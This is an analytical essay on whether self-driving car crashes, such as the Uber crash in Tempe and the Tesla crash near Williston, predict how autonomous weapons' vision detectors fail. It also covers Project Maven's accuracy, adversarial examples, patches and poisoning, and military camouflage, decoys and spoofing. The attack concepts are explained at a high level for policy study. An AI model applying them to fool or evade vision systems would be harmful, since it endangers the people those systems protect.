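# Road crashes and battlefield deception: how far driving failures predict the failures of autonomous weapons

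## The driving-crash analogy and the objection from deception

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. To do that among moving vehicles and people, it has to recognise objects in the output of a camera, radar or other sensor. The leading way to build that ability is machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. Automated cars already rely on machine learning to find trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Their failures are also on public record, because companies that run them on American roads must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, while armed forces publish little about how their own systems fail. Several writers have therefore drawn the driving-crash analogy, which uses perception failures in automated-car crashes to predict likely failures in autonomous weapons.

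One objection to the analogy is that soldiers hide, disguise and fake targets on purpose, whereas almost nobody arranges a road scene to fool a car. If that difference matters, the crash record leaves out a source of error, and autonomous weapons would fail more often than the cars have. How much it matters depends on how a detector processes an image and where its errors come from.

### How a detector works

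A detector is a model that finds objects in sensor data and gives each one a class and a confidence score. Developers usually train it on a large collection of images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labeled it with a class from a fixed list, such as truck, bus or pedestrian. Training software runs the images through the model many times, adjusting the model's internal numbers, which may run into the millions, to bring its output closer to the human labels. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like, so the model relies on whatever pixel patterns separated trucks from everything else in those images, and these may not be the features a person would use.

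Given a new image, the detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. Designers choose a decision threshold, and the system acts only on boxes that score at or above it. Suppose a field holds four trucks, a shed and a boulder. For the class "truck", the detector gives the trucks scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, the shed 0.60 and the boulder 0.20. With the threshold at 0.5, the system reports three trucks and the shed. The truck that scored 0.30 is a miss, or false negative, which is a real object of the sought class that the system fails to report. The shed is a false alarm, or false positive, which is a report of the sought class where there is none. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses a second truck. Lowering it to 0.25 finds all four trucks but keeps the false alarm.

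As long as the shed scores higher than a real truck, no threshold can prevent both errors. Designers have to choose between them based on the harm each would do. A car that misses a truck may drive into it, while a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily. For a weapon, a miss lets an enemy vehicle pass, and a false alarm can send a missile into the shed. Camouflage causes misses by pushing a truck's score below the threshold, and a decoy, a false target meant to draw attention or fire, causes false alarms by scoring above it.

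A score of 0.9 sometimes comes close to a 90% chance of being right on images like those in the training data, but nothing guarantees this on other images. The law-of-war article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* recounts an experiment in which researchers altered an object so that an otherwise accurate algorithm labelled it "rifle" with about 90% certainty, however they turned or flipped it. A high score means that the input pushes the calculation strongly towards one class, without any separate check that the class is correct.

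Detectors are weakest under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society by Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now an engineering professor at George Mason University, shows a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in a 3D simulator. Each appears in a normal pose and three odd ones, with the label and probability that a deep-learning algorithm gave each picture. The algorithm misidentified vehicles in the odd poses. Cummings writes that a bus on its side is rare in everyday driving, but such poses are typical of a battlefield. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, says more generally that an autonomous system needs field data that match the data used to develop and test it, and that the conditions of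 armed conflict make field data hard to collect.

The overturned bus and the data mismatch can both lead a detector to make errors without an enemy trying to cause them. War is an unfamiliar environment for a detector even when nobody is trying to fool it, which is enough to give the driving-crash analogy some initial support.

### Cummings's argument from the crash record

Cummings has compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars for years. Her chapter in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) cited the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, whom a self-driving car failed to detect. It added that identifying a specific truck carrying specific people, with enough certainty to launch a weapon, is several orders of magnitude harder. She makes the argument most fully in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (Cummings, 2026),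 which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published that February. Because militaries do not share their performance problems, she uses crash reports collected by the American regulator and sorts the California crashes of 2023 into four categories.

| Category of crash | Share | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the vehicle behind runs into it |
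| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another road user does something that the car's software did not predict |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly and carries out a bad plan, for instance around a bicycle |

The largest figure, 50%, is better read as an upper limit on crashes caused by phantom obstacles than as a count of them. Cummings calls these detections "possible" because she infers them from the form of the crash. Other vehicles hit the automated car from behind in half of the cases, against about 30% for human drivers. Her source for the human rate, Goodall (2021), *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reports an even higher share for automated vehicles, 73% of their crashes in autonomous mode. The pattern is therefore real, but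 a driver can also run into a car that has braked for something real or is standing at a red light.

After discussing the crashes, Cummings describes four types of failure that she expects AI-enabled weapons to share with self-driving cars. These overlap with the four crash categories but are a separate list.

- **Hallucinations** are false alarms, reports of objects that do not exist. She says that nobody has a known way of preventing them.
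- **Poor handling of uncertainty** shows up when a scene departs from what the system learned. Her main example is the Cruise robotaxi that in October 2023 hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with the woman underneath.
- **Latent failure modes** are weaknesses that stay hidden until a system meets the real world.
- **Planning failures** are bad decisions made on a correct picture of the scene.

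The list has no separate entry for misses, which account for only a tenth of the crashes. This is a slight problem for applying the list to war, because a hiding enemy hopes to be missed.

Her practical argument relies mostly on the third type. According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only the two small categories, missed detections and planning mistakes. The other two, which make up 83% of the crashes, emerged after companies put the cars on real streets. She concludes that simulation cannot make a data-driven system ready for successful deployment, and that an armed force that tests its AI only in simulation may never find the latent failures. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges, and the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to agree on specific testing protocols. She prefers this to an outright ban on AI in weapons, which she considers impractical because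 the same AI is used in home devices and the route planners of commercial aircraft. Cummings (2025) takes a stricter position on generative AI in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calling for a moratorium until researchers can model and predict the AI's hallucinations.

She herself reports two facts that limit how far the crash record applies to weapons. First, most AI in today's weapons is rule-based, so the analogy applies much less to those weapons than to the neural-network systems that militaries are now trying to introduce. Second, no company runs a fully self-driving car, since remote staff interpret difficult scenes for the cars or take over the controls. The crash record therefore shows how detectors perform with human help. A weapon that moves too fast for human oversight would lack that help, so crash figures could understate how often it would fail, even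 if no enemy interfered.

Cummings's paper does not discuss an enemy's use of decoys, adversarial inputs or spoofing, which means sending a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real. The "others" whose unexpected actions cause a third of the crashes are ordinary road users who mean the car no harm. She does write that the vulnerabilities are "amplified in military contexts", but her reasons are higher stakes and a thinner margin for error, which would both apply even if the opposing army knew nothing about machine learning. Her 2026 argument omits a one-sentence warning from her earlier essay in Technology and Society that an attacker could exploit the weaknesses of computer vision, as researchers had already shown with street signs and face recognition. A test range built only to find latent failures would reveal problems with mud, smoke and odd angles, but it would reveal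 vulnerability to deception only if someone there were assigned to deceive the system.

### Systems that an enemy wants to fail

Ten years before Cummings's paper, Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) treated the opponent as central to the question. The report, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The theory holds that some serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts act quickly on one another, however careful the operators are. Scharre applies it to the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where two of the system's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

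He then draws a contrast with the civilian systems that the theory usually covers. Everyone who works on a nuclear power plant, an airliner or a spacecraft wants it to run safely. Military systems operate against adversaries, who are "their very reason for being". Scharre lists six ways in which this competition adds to the possible failures:

1. Incomplete information.
2. A faster pace of interactions.
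3. Unanticipated interactions between the opposing sides' systems. Competitors do not show each other their algorithms, so nobody can test the combination beforehand.
4. Hacking.
5. Spoofing, which he glosses as sending false data.
6. Behavioural hacking, the exploitation of a system's predictable behaviour.

Only spoofing and behavioural hacking come close to fooling a detector, and Scharre's main example involves neither. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack. Satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, a natural cause of the same general kind as a shadow that makes a car brake. The false alarm was so dangerous because of the rivalry between the two countries, which left Soviet leaders with minutes to decide and no reason to believe an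 American denial. An opponent can therefore raise the risk by causing new errors or by making ordinary errors more dangerous. The objection to the driving-crash analogy rests only on the first, so it is narrower than Scharre's account of adversarial risk.

Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, extended Scharre's contrast to cars in *Autonomous AI in War*, an article for Mind Matters. Developers can test a self-driving car over long distances in peaceful surroundings, he wrote, and terrorism aside "no one is trying to game the system and make the car crash." A military designer faces an intelligent enemy who looks for contingencies that nobody considered. The designer must answer each countermeasure, so the design is never finished in the way he thinks car software can be. Marks still favours developing autonomous weapons as a deterrent.

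American policy already requires developers to plan for such an enemy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, requires testing that gives confidence that a system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still listed this requirement in March 2026. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had earlier advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence its input, at least until researchers understand the attacks better (EFF, 2018). Mike Kramer, a Marine who became an AI specialist, looked at the same weakness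 from the attacker's side, telling a special-operations conference that the enemy's autonomous systems were "an attack surface" (Breaking Defense, 2019).

A few writers had made the connection in the opposite direction, from a crash to deception. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida drove into a tractor-trailer after failing to distinguish its white side from a bright sky. Within days of the crash becoming public, Manaugh (2016), who writes about architecture and cities, published *Robot War and the Future of Perceptual Deception* on his site BLDGBLOG. He asked what people could learn from the accident about deliberately confusing military robots, and imagined a city under attack whose residents fill it with mirrors, smoke and light-absorbing fabric. Part of this had a basis in the laboratory. John Rogers, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had told him that rubber-lined corridors absorbed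 the laser light his robots navigated by, and that mirrors made the robots act as if there were more rooms behind the glass. Atherton's *In Future Wars, We'll Have To Fool Robots*, in *Popular Science*, tied the idea to Sun Tzu's remark that all warfare is based on deception. Shelley (2016), in *The machine readable roadway*, observed that the trailer had in a way been camouflaged.

Manaugh's question complicates the objection because it suggests that an enemy could learn of a weakness from an accidental crash and later exploit it deliberately. On that view, crash records may provide good evidence of which tricks would work, but little evidence of how often anyone would try them.

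### Three kinds of input

The discussion so far has combined several causes of detector failure. It helps to separate them because they require different evidence.

An **unplanned unusual input** is a rare or odd scene that nobody arranged to cause an error, such as the white trailer against the sky or a bus that has rolled onto its side.

**Deliberate deception** is any change to a scene or signal made to cause an error. Much of it is not tuned to any particular model. A crew that paints a truck the colour of the sky, or hangs a net over it, needs only a rough idea of how sensors work, not access to the software behind them. The same paint may also fool a human observer.

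An **optimised attack** is deception computed using a model. A detector calculates its score from pixel values, so an attacker who has the model can work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. The attacker adjusts the pixels in the useful direction, recalculates, and repeats until the truck's score drops below the detection threshold or the shed's rises above it. The resulting input is an adversarial example. The change may be invisible to people or look like meaningless decoration. If the attacker confines it to a pattern that can be printed or painted and placed in the scene, the result is an adversarial patch. The attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and black-box if the attacker has no access to it. A black-box attacker may compute the pattern on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

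The last two kinds are distinguished by method rather than effectiveness. Someone who paints a truck white after reading about the Tesla crash exploits a known weakness of machine vision but computes nothing, so the paint counts as ordinary deception even if it works better than a patch. Poisoning falls outside this division because the adversary corrupts the training data, which changes the model rather than the scene in front of the sensor (GCSP, 2022).

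Policy papers tend to use a coarser division. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists "brittleness" and "adversarial vulnerability" as separate risks that designers have to address before a weapon reaches the field. This separates accidents from attacks but groups camouflage nets with computed patches. Militaries have long used camouflage nets, while computed patches come from research laboratories, and it takes experiments to find out whether they work in rain, at a distance and on a moving camera.

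### The objection in five steps

Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Driving crashes that result from perception failures come from inputs that nobody chose in order to cause a failure.
2. On a battlefield, an opponent chooses part of what the detector receives.
3. Inputs chosen to cause failures cause more of them than inputs that nobody chose.
4. Crash evidence therefore understates how often the detectors of autonomous weapons would fail.
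5. Physical research on adversarial examples can measure the difference.

Marks comes close to stating the first two steps, and Scharre supplies much of the support for the second and third. The fourth is the conclusion that matters for the driving-crash analogy. It is that the crashes are evidence about weapons but are biased in a known direction, which is a weaker charge than calling them irrelevant. The fifth is a claim about method, and someone could accept the other four without it. It includes the word "physical" because an attack that works on image files loses effect when it is printed, placed outdoors and filmed, a loss known as the digital-to-physical gap. Each of the five steps can be disputed.

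## How perception fails when nobody is trying to fool it

The objection's first step is the claim that nobody arranged the inputs behind perception failures on the road. Testing it requires an investigation that recovered the sensors' output and what the software did with it. A list of collisions is not enough, because a bad detection, a bad plan or an inattentive driver can each cause the same damage. American investigators published such an investigation of the death in Tempe, Arizona, that Cummings cited in 2018, and a less detailed one of the Florida Tesla crash that prompted Manaugh's essay.

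### Tempe, from first detection to impact

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data, obtained from Uber, to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The system recorded no sensor faults during the trip.

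Uber's software handled an object in three stages. First it combined the sensor data, detected the object and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if unknown. Then it predicted the object's path from the goal associated with its class (a vehicle in a lane will normally continue along it) and its tracking history, the record of where it had already been. Finally it checked whether the predicted path crossed the car's own, and slowed or steered the car if it did.

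Two rules in the second stage caused much of the failure. If an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as though it had just appeared. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

The table follows the woman through these rules. Radar supplied the first class and lidar all the later ones.

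| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
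| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Going by the lane widths in the report, she walked about 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds. Two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane. The software had those positions but discarded them each time it reclassified her. Whenever a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software applied its assumed goal for a "vehicle" or "bicycle" and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane instead of across it. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the car's lane, and that plan no longer worked.

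Avoiding her now required braking harder than 0.71 g, the most the software could apply. In such emergencies, Uber had designed the software to hold off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, no permitted braking could prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make the impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

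### Recognition and the software around it

In the Tempe crash, the car's radar detected the woman about 350 feet away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the system was supposed to detect a pedestrian or just something in the road.

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software could not predict her path. It never classified her correctly, it ignored the tracking history of objects whose class had changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Only the first is a recognition failure; the other two are design choices in the software that used the detector's output. If the software had kept using her tracking history after each change of class, it would have had her direction and speed even when the labels were wrong, and could have projected her into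 the car's lane well before the last second.

Recognition was more at fault in the Tempe crash than a common account suggests. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, gives this some support. It says the system never classified the woman who was killed as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. A few pages earlier, however, it explains that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians in that position but could still predict their path from their measured speed, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The final report keeps this explanation. On that reading, the software could have classified her correctly but failed to, so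 Tempe was a real recognition failure that other design choices then made fatal.

Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, remove the one-second pause before hard braking, and brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. It then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber told the investigators that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran this simulation itself and tested all the changes together, so the result cannot show how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from remembering where she had been. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the pause, although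 its cars were by then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

Other evidence suggests that the scene was not especially hard. The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving to keep the Volvo's radars and its own from interfering with each other. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model and year either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone, but a human who was paying attention might have done as well as the standard Volvo, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

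People crossing mid-block were not rare on this route either. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers. A city count found 66 pedestrians along that stretch of road in one day. The scene was unplanned, but it was unusual only in that it fell outside what the software could represent.

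Uber's earlier crash record gave almost no warning of how its system would eventually kill a person. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one, an operator took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, and in two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped Uber car. Only the remaining case, in which a car hit a bent bollard leaning into its lane, looks like a perception failure.

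### A trailer seen from the side

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a highway and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer at 74 mph, killing the car's driver. The usual explanation, that the white trailer was hard to see against a bright sky, came from Tesla.

Colour plays a smaller role in the official findings. The NTSB found that the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concluded that the trailer was in view for at least seven seconds before impact. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed its defect investigation, explains the failure by what the system had been built to detect.

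Tesla's emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's processor classified targets using a large dataset of images of the rears of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not what NHTSA calls a "true" target. The radar was meant to respond to vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the trailer was crossing. None of the dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers that NHTSA asked had designed the emergency braking in vehicles up to the 2016 model year to stop for crossing vehicles.

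The agency also ran tests in which it drove a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes towards a realistic artificial car that crossed or turned in front of them. Neither responded effectively, so the failure did not depend on white paint or a bright sky. Colour may still have contributed in Florida, but a trailer of almost any colour would probably have got the same response.

Manaugh's idea is that people could learn from the crash how to confuse military robots, but a crash can show that a system has a weakness and still mislead people about what the weakness is. Someone who took the popular explanation at face value would paint trucks the colour of the sky. The investigation suggests that it would be simpler to approach such a system side-on.

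NHTSA found no defect, because the braking had worked as designed and Autopilot required drivers to watch the road. The repair the agency described, unlike Uber's, left the detector unchanged. Tesla added a "strike out" feature that disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored repeated warnings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, in which another Tesla using partial automation drove under the side of a semitrailer, which sheared off its roof. The resemblance between the crashes does not by itself prove that perception failed in the same way, but better driver monitoring would not have improved the camera system's ability to recognize a trailer from the side.

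In both the Williston and Tempe crashes, the designers had also accepted a greater risk of reacting too late in exchange for fewer false alarms. Uber's system paused before braking, while Tesla's required two sensors to agree and used classification software designed to avoid needless braking. The robotaxis in Cummings's figures for 2023 seem to reflect the opposite trade-off, since up to half of their crashes may have resulted from braking for nothing. The mix of errors in a crash record therefore partly reflects the trade-off a company chose. A weapon's designers would choose theirs for other reasons, so the proportions of misses and false alarms on the road are a poor guide to the proportions in war, even if the underlying detectors are equally good.

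### Accidental decoys

In both crashes the software failed to respond to a real hazard. Software can also make the opposite error and respond to something harmless as if it were a hazard, and in those cases it is harder to distinguish accident from deception.

If a delivery van has a life-size photograph of a cyclist across its rear doors, a camera-based detector may well draw a box around the photograph and give it a score of 0.9 for "bicyclist". This is a false alarm. The advertiser wanted the photograph to look convincing to customers and did not intend to cause an error, so it counts as an unplanned unusual input, and one could call it an accidental decoy. A lidar would measure a flat surface at the same distance as the van's doors, so a system with several sensors could reject the cyclist by requiring the sensors to agree. However, that rule also filters out real objects that one sensor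 handles badly, as happened with Tesla's system in Florida.

A real stop sign lying face-out on a road crew's truck poses a different problem. A detector that reports a stop sign is correct, but the software makes a mistake if it then brakes for a sign that does not govern the road. This is closer to the second half of what went wrong in Tempe, where rules attached to a class of object produced a bad prediction. Better recognition would not help and might hurt, because a better detector would report the sign from further away.

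In the safety tests, Thatcham's pedestrian was a dummy and NHTSA's crossing car was artificial. Strictly speaking, a car that brakes for a dummy has raised a false alarm, but the tester counts it as a success. Road testing depends on detectors responding to imitations as they would to the real thing, so a manufacturer would gain nothing by training its system to tell dummies from people. The buyer of a weapon, however, wants a detector that does not respond to an imitation tank. Braking tests of this kind do not measure that ability, and crash reports are unlikely to reveal it either, because fake pedestrians are rarely found on roads.

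Now suppose someone hangs the cyclist photograph over a street to stop automated cars. This is deliberate deception, but the picture and the detector's score could be the same as before, so investigators can identify deception only from what people were doing. In Tempe a woman was crossing the road, and near Williston a truck driver was turning into a side road. Nothing in the investigations suggests that either of them, or anyone else, wanted to confuse a car. People do sometimes interfere with automated cars on purpose, but the first step of the objection holds for these two crashes.

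Perception does fail when nobody is trying to fool it, but the phrase "perception failures" only partly describes these crashes. In Tempe, misclassification was one of several causes, and near Williston the system performed as designed. Predicting how a weapon's detector will behave from these crashes requires separating out the effects of path prediction, braking rules and distracted drivers, and few crash reports contain enough detail to do that.

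### Military recognition without an enemy's help

The closest military equivalent to the Williston trailer is an Air Force experiment. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program had performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, and it had to find several missiles from almost directly above. According to Simpson, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data.

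A detector trained on the rears of vehicles failed on the side of a trailer, and one trained on slanting views of a missile failed on views from overhead. In both cases the object was real and in plain sight, and only the angle was new. This is distribution shift, the kind of military error that crash evidence resembles most closely. The missile detector's confidence stayed near 90% even as its accuracy fell, so a commander could not have discarded most of its mistakes by setting a confidence threshold. The published Williston findings include no comparable confidence score.

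The trial is weak evidence of how large the problem is. Simpson gave a rough figure in a talk, with no count of images and no definition of "accurate", and the testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together. By March 2026 Air Force Times was overstating the result as 25% accuracy "in real conditions", when the original article described a test. No one spoofed anything in the trial, although the original article called the result a reminder of how vulnerable AI is to spoofing. AI may be vulnerable, but a program's failure on genuine data is weak evidence of what it would do with false data.

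According to the same article, such gaps are harder to close in the military than on the road because the right images are harder to collect. When a driverless car does badly from some angle or in some light, researchers can easily photograph more pedestrians and streetlights, but they can't do the same for Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind. Developers have begun to fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. The Tempe crash is a reason not to overstate this difference, because more data helps only if the software is designed to use it. Uber's software had no way to represent someone crossing mid-block, even after 50,000 trips along one route.

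The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, and it has since grown into a targeting platform used across the American armed forces. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes its first deployment, in Somalia. Special-operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped them, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

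Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a more favorable report from the time. It said that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. The magazine placed those trials in the Middle East, so the two accounts may concern different footage. Both could also be true of the same footage. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the algorithm marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are false alarms. An "accuracy" figure given without a definition may measure missed objects, false alarms or something else.

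The next recorded failure came when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a podcast about Manson's book. American staff gathered more satellite images, called the technology companies for better algorithms and retrained them overnight using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The system then began to find targets. By May the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed on 267, according to Kraus. A shortage of training data can therefore end quickly once a war begins and the enemy's vehicles are out in the open, but this does little for the soldiers who fight in the first days.

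Snow still reduced Maven's accuracy after retraining, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The Kyiv Independent reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times gave the same 84% and 60% figures for objects in general, and reported that Maven's accuracy fell to under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Both accounts rely on the same Bloomberg report, so the second does not confirm the first. The figures do not include a human score for snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the algorithm and how much from pictures in which nobody could find a tank.

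These numbers are at least two years old, and the models they describe have probably been replaced. People still cite them partly because little else is public. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

Some of the tanks may also have been hidden, which is a more serious problem here. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". The article presents the Maven figures as confirmation, but they cannot confirm his remark, because the only causes published with them are weather and visibility, not camouflage. They do not rule it out either. If Maven's 60% came from images of an actual battlefield, it reflects both ordinary difficulty and deliberate concealment, in unknown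 proportions. The Air Force trial involved a far simpler system, but it is a clearer example of failure without deception, because nothing in Simpson's account involves an opponent.

One recent disaster probably does not belong with these cases. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped select the target. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation, but according to an Air Force Times account based on other news reports, the building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American planners took its coordinates from outdated intelligence. If that account is correct, the error was in the records the planners used, not in a detector's reading of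 an image, and a detector that correctly identified the target as a building would not have prevented the strike.

Automatic target recognition appears to be less advanced on board weapons than in command centres. Manson says it has not succeeded on the American drones she investigated. Engineers took Maven algorithms used to find objects such as tanks in satellite images, trained them on pictures of Chinese warships and adapted them to drone cameras. The adapted algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributes the disappointing results largely to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so perception was only part of the problem.

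Some of the people she interviewed would use such algorithms anyway. Their argument, as Bateman and Manson discuss it, is that in a war at sea, commercial ships and small civilian boats would have had time to leave the area. An algorithm would then be good enough if it could detect a vessel, even if it could not identify it and might lose track of it. Uber's software in Tempe failed in much the same way. It detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification and repeatedly lost the object's tracking history. The plan for war at sea depends on civilians having left the area, and the algorithm would have no way to check that they had.

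## How armies deceive sensors, and now machine vision

The objection's second step is that an opponent on a battlefield chooses part of what the detector receives. This is hardly in doubt for war in general, since armies were misleading enemy lookouts long before detectors existed. It is less clear which of their methods affect a detector, and whether anyone has begun to develop new ones to deceive machine vision.

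### Six ways to mislead a sensor

American military doctrine groups concealment, camouflage and decoys together as ways to stop an enemy from finding and identifying troops and equipment, according to Robitaille (2025) in a review of decoys for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders. Disguise, jamming and spoofing can also mislead sensors.

Concealment puts something between the sensor and the object, such as a wood, a roof or smoke. Camouflage changes the surface or outline of a visible object so that it blends into the background or is harder to recognise. Disguise makes a real military object look like a less interesting one, as when a crew fits a tank with the canvas body of a lorry. A decoy imitates an object that is somewhere else or does not exist. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, which can blind a radar or cut a drone off from its operator. Spoofing replaces the true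 signal with a false one.

| Method | Sensors it acts on | Error it seeks | Fools people or machines? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concealment | Cameras, and any other sensor that the cover blocks | Miss | Both |
| Camouflage | Mainly cameras; special nets also work on heat sensors and radar | Miss, or the wrong class | Usually both |
| Disguise | Mainly cameras | The wrong class | Both |
| Decoy | Cameras; heat sensors and radar if it copies heat and echo | False alarm | Both, if the copy is good enough |
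| Jamming | Radar, navigation receivers, radio links | Miss, or loss of position or contact | Machines, though operators often notice |
| Spoofing | Navigation receivers, radar, lidar | False position or false object | Machines, and people who trust their readings |

Camouflage that makes a vehicle hard for people to find tends to lower a detector's score too. It can also make a vehicle hard to identify even when it is easy to see. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a detector for 15 classes of military vehicle, trained on only 24 real photographs of each. To test it against camouflage, the researchers collected web pictures of seven of the classes, including 93 of vehicles under foliage, 141 of vehicles under netting, and some of vehicles with multispectral camouflage. Most were taken close up at ground level, so the vehicles were still clearly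 visible. They were hard to tell apart, though, because six of the classes all have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks.

Whether a misclassification counts as a miss depends on what the weapon is set to attack. A weapon searching only for howitzers would pass over a netted howitzer that its detector labels "tank", but one that attacks any armoured vehicle would still strike it. Close-up photographs are also weak evidence of what a drone would detect from a kilometre away, where the same netting might prevent detection altogether.

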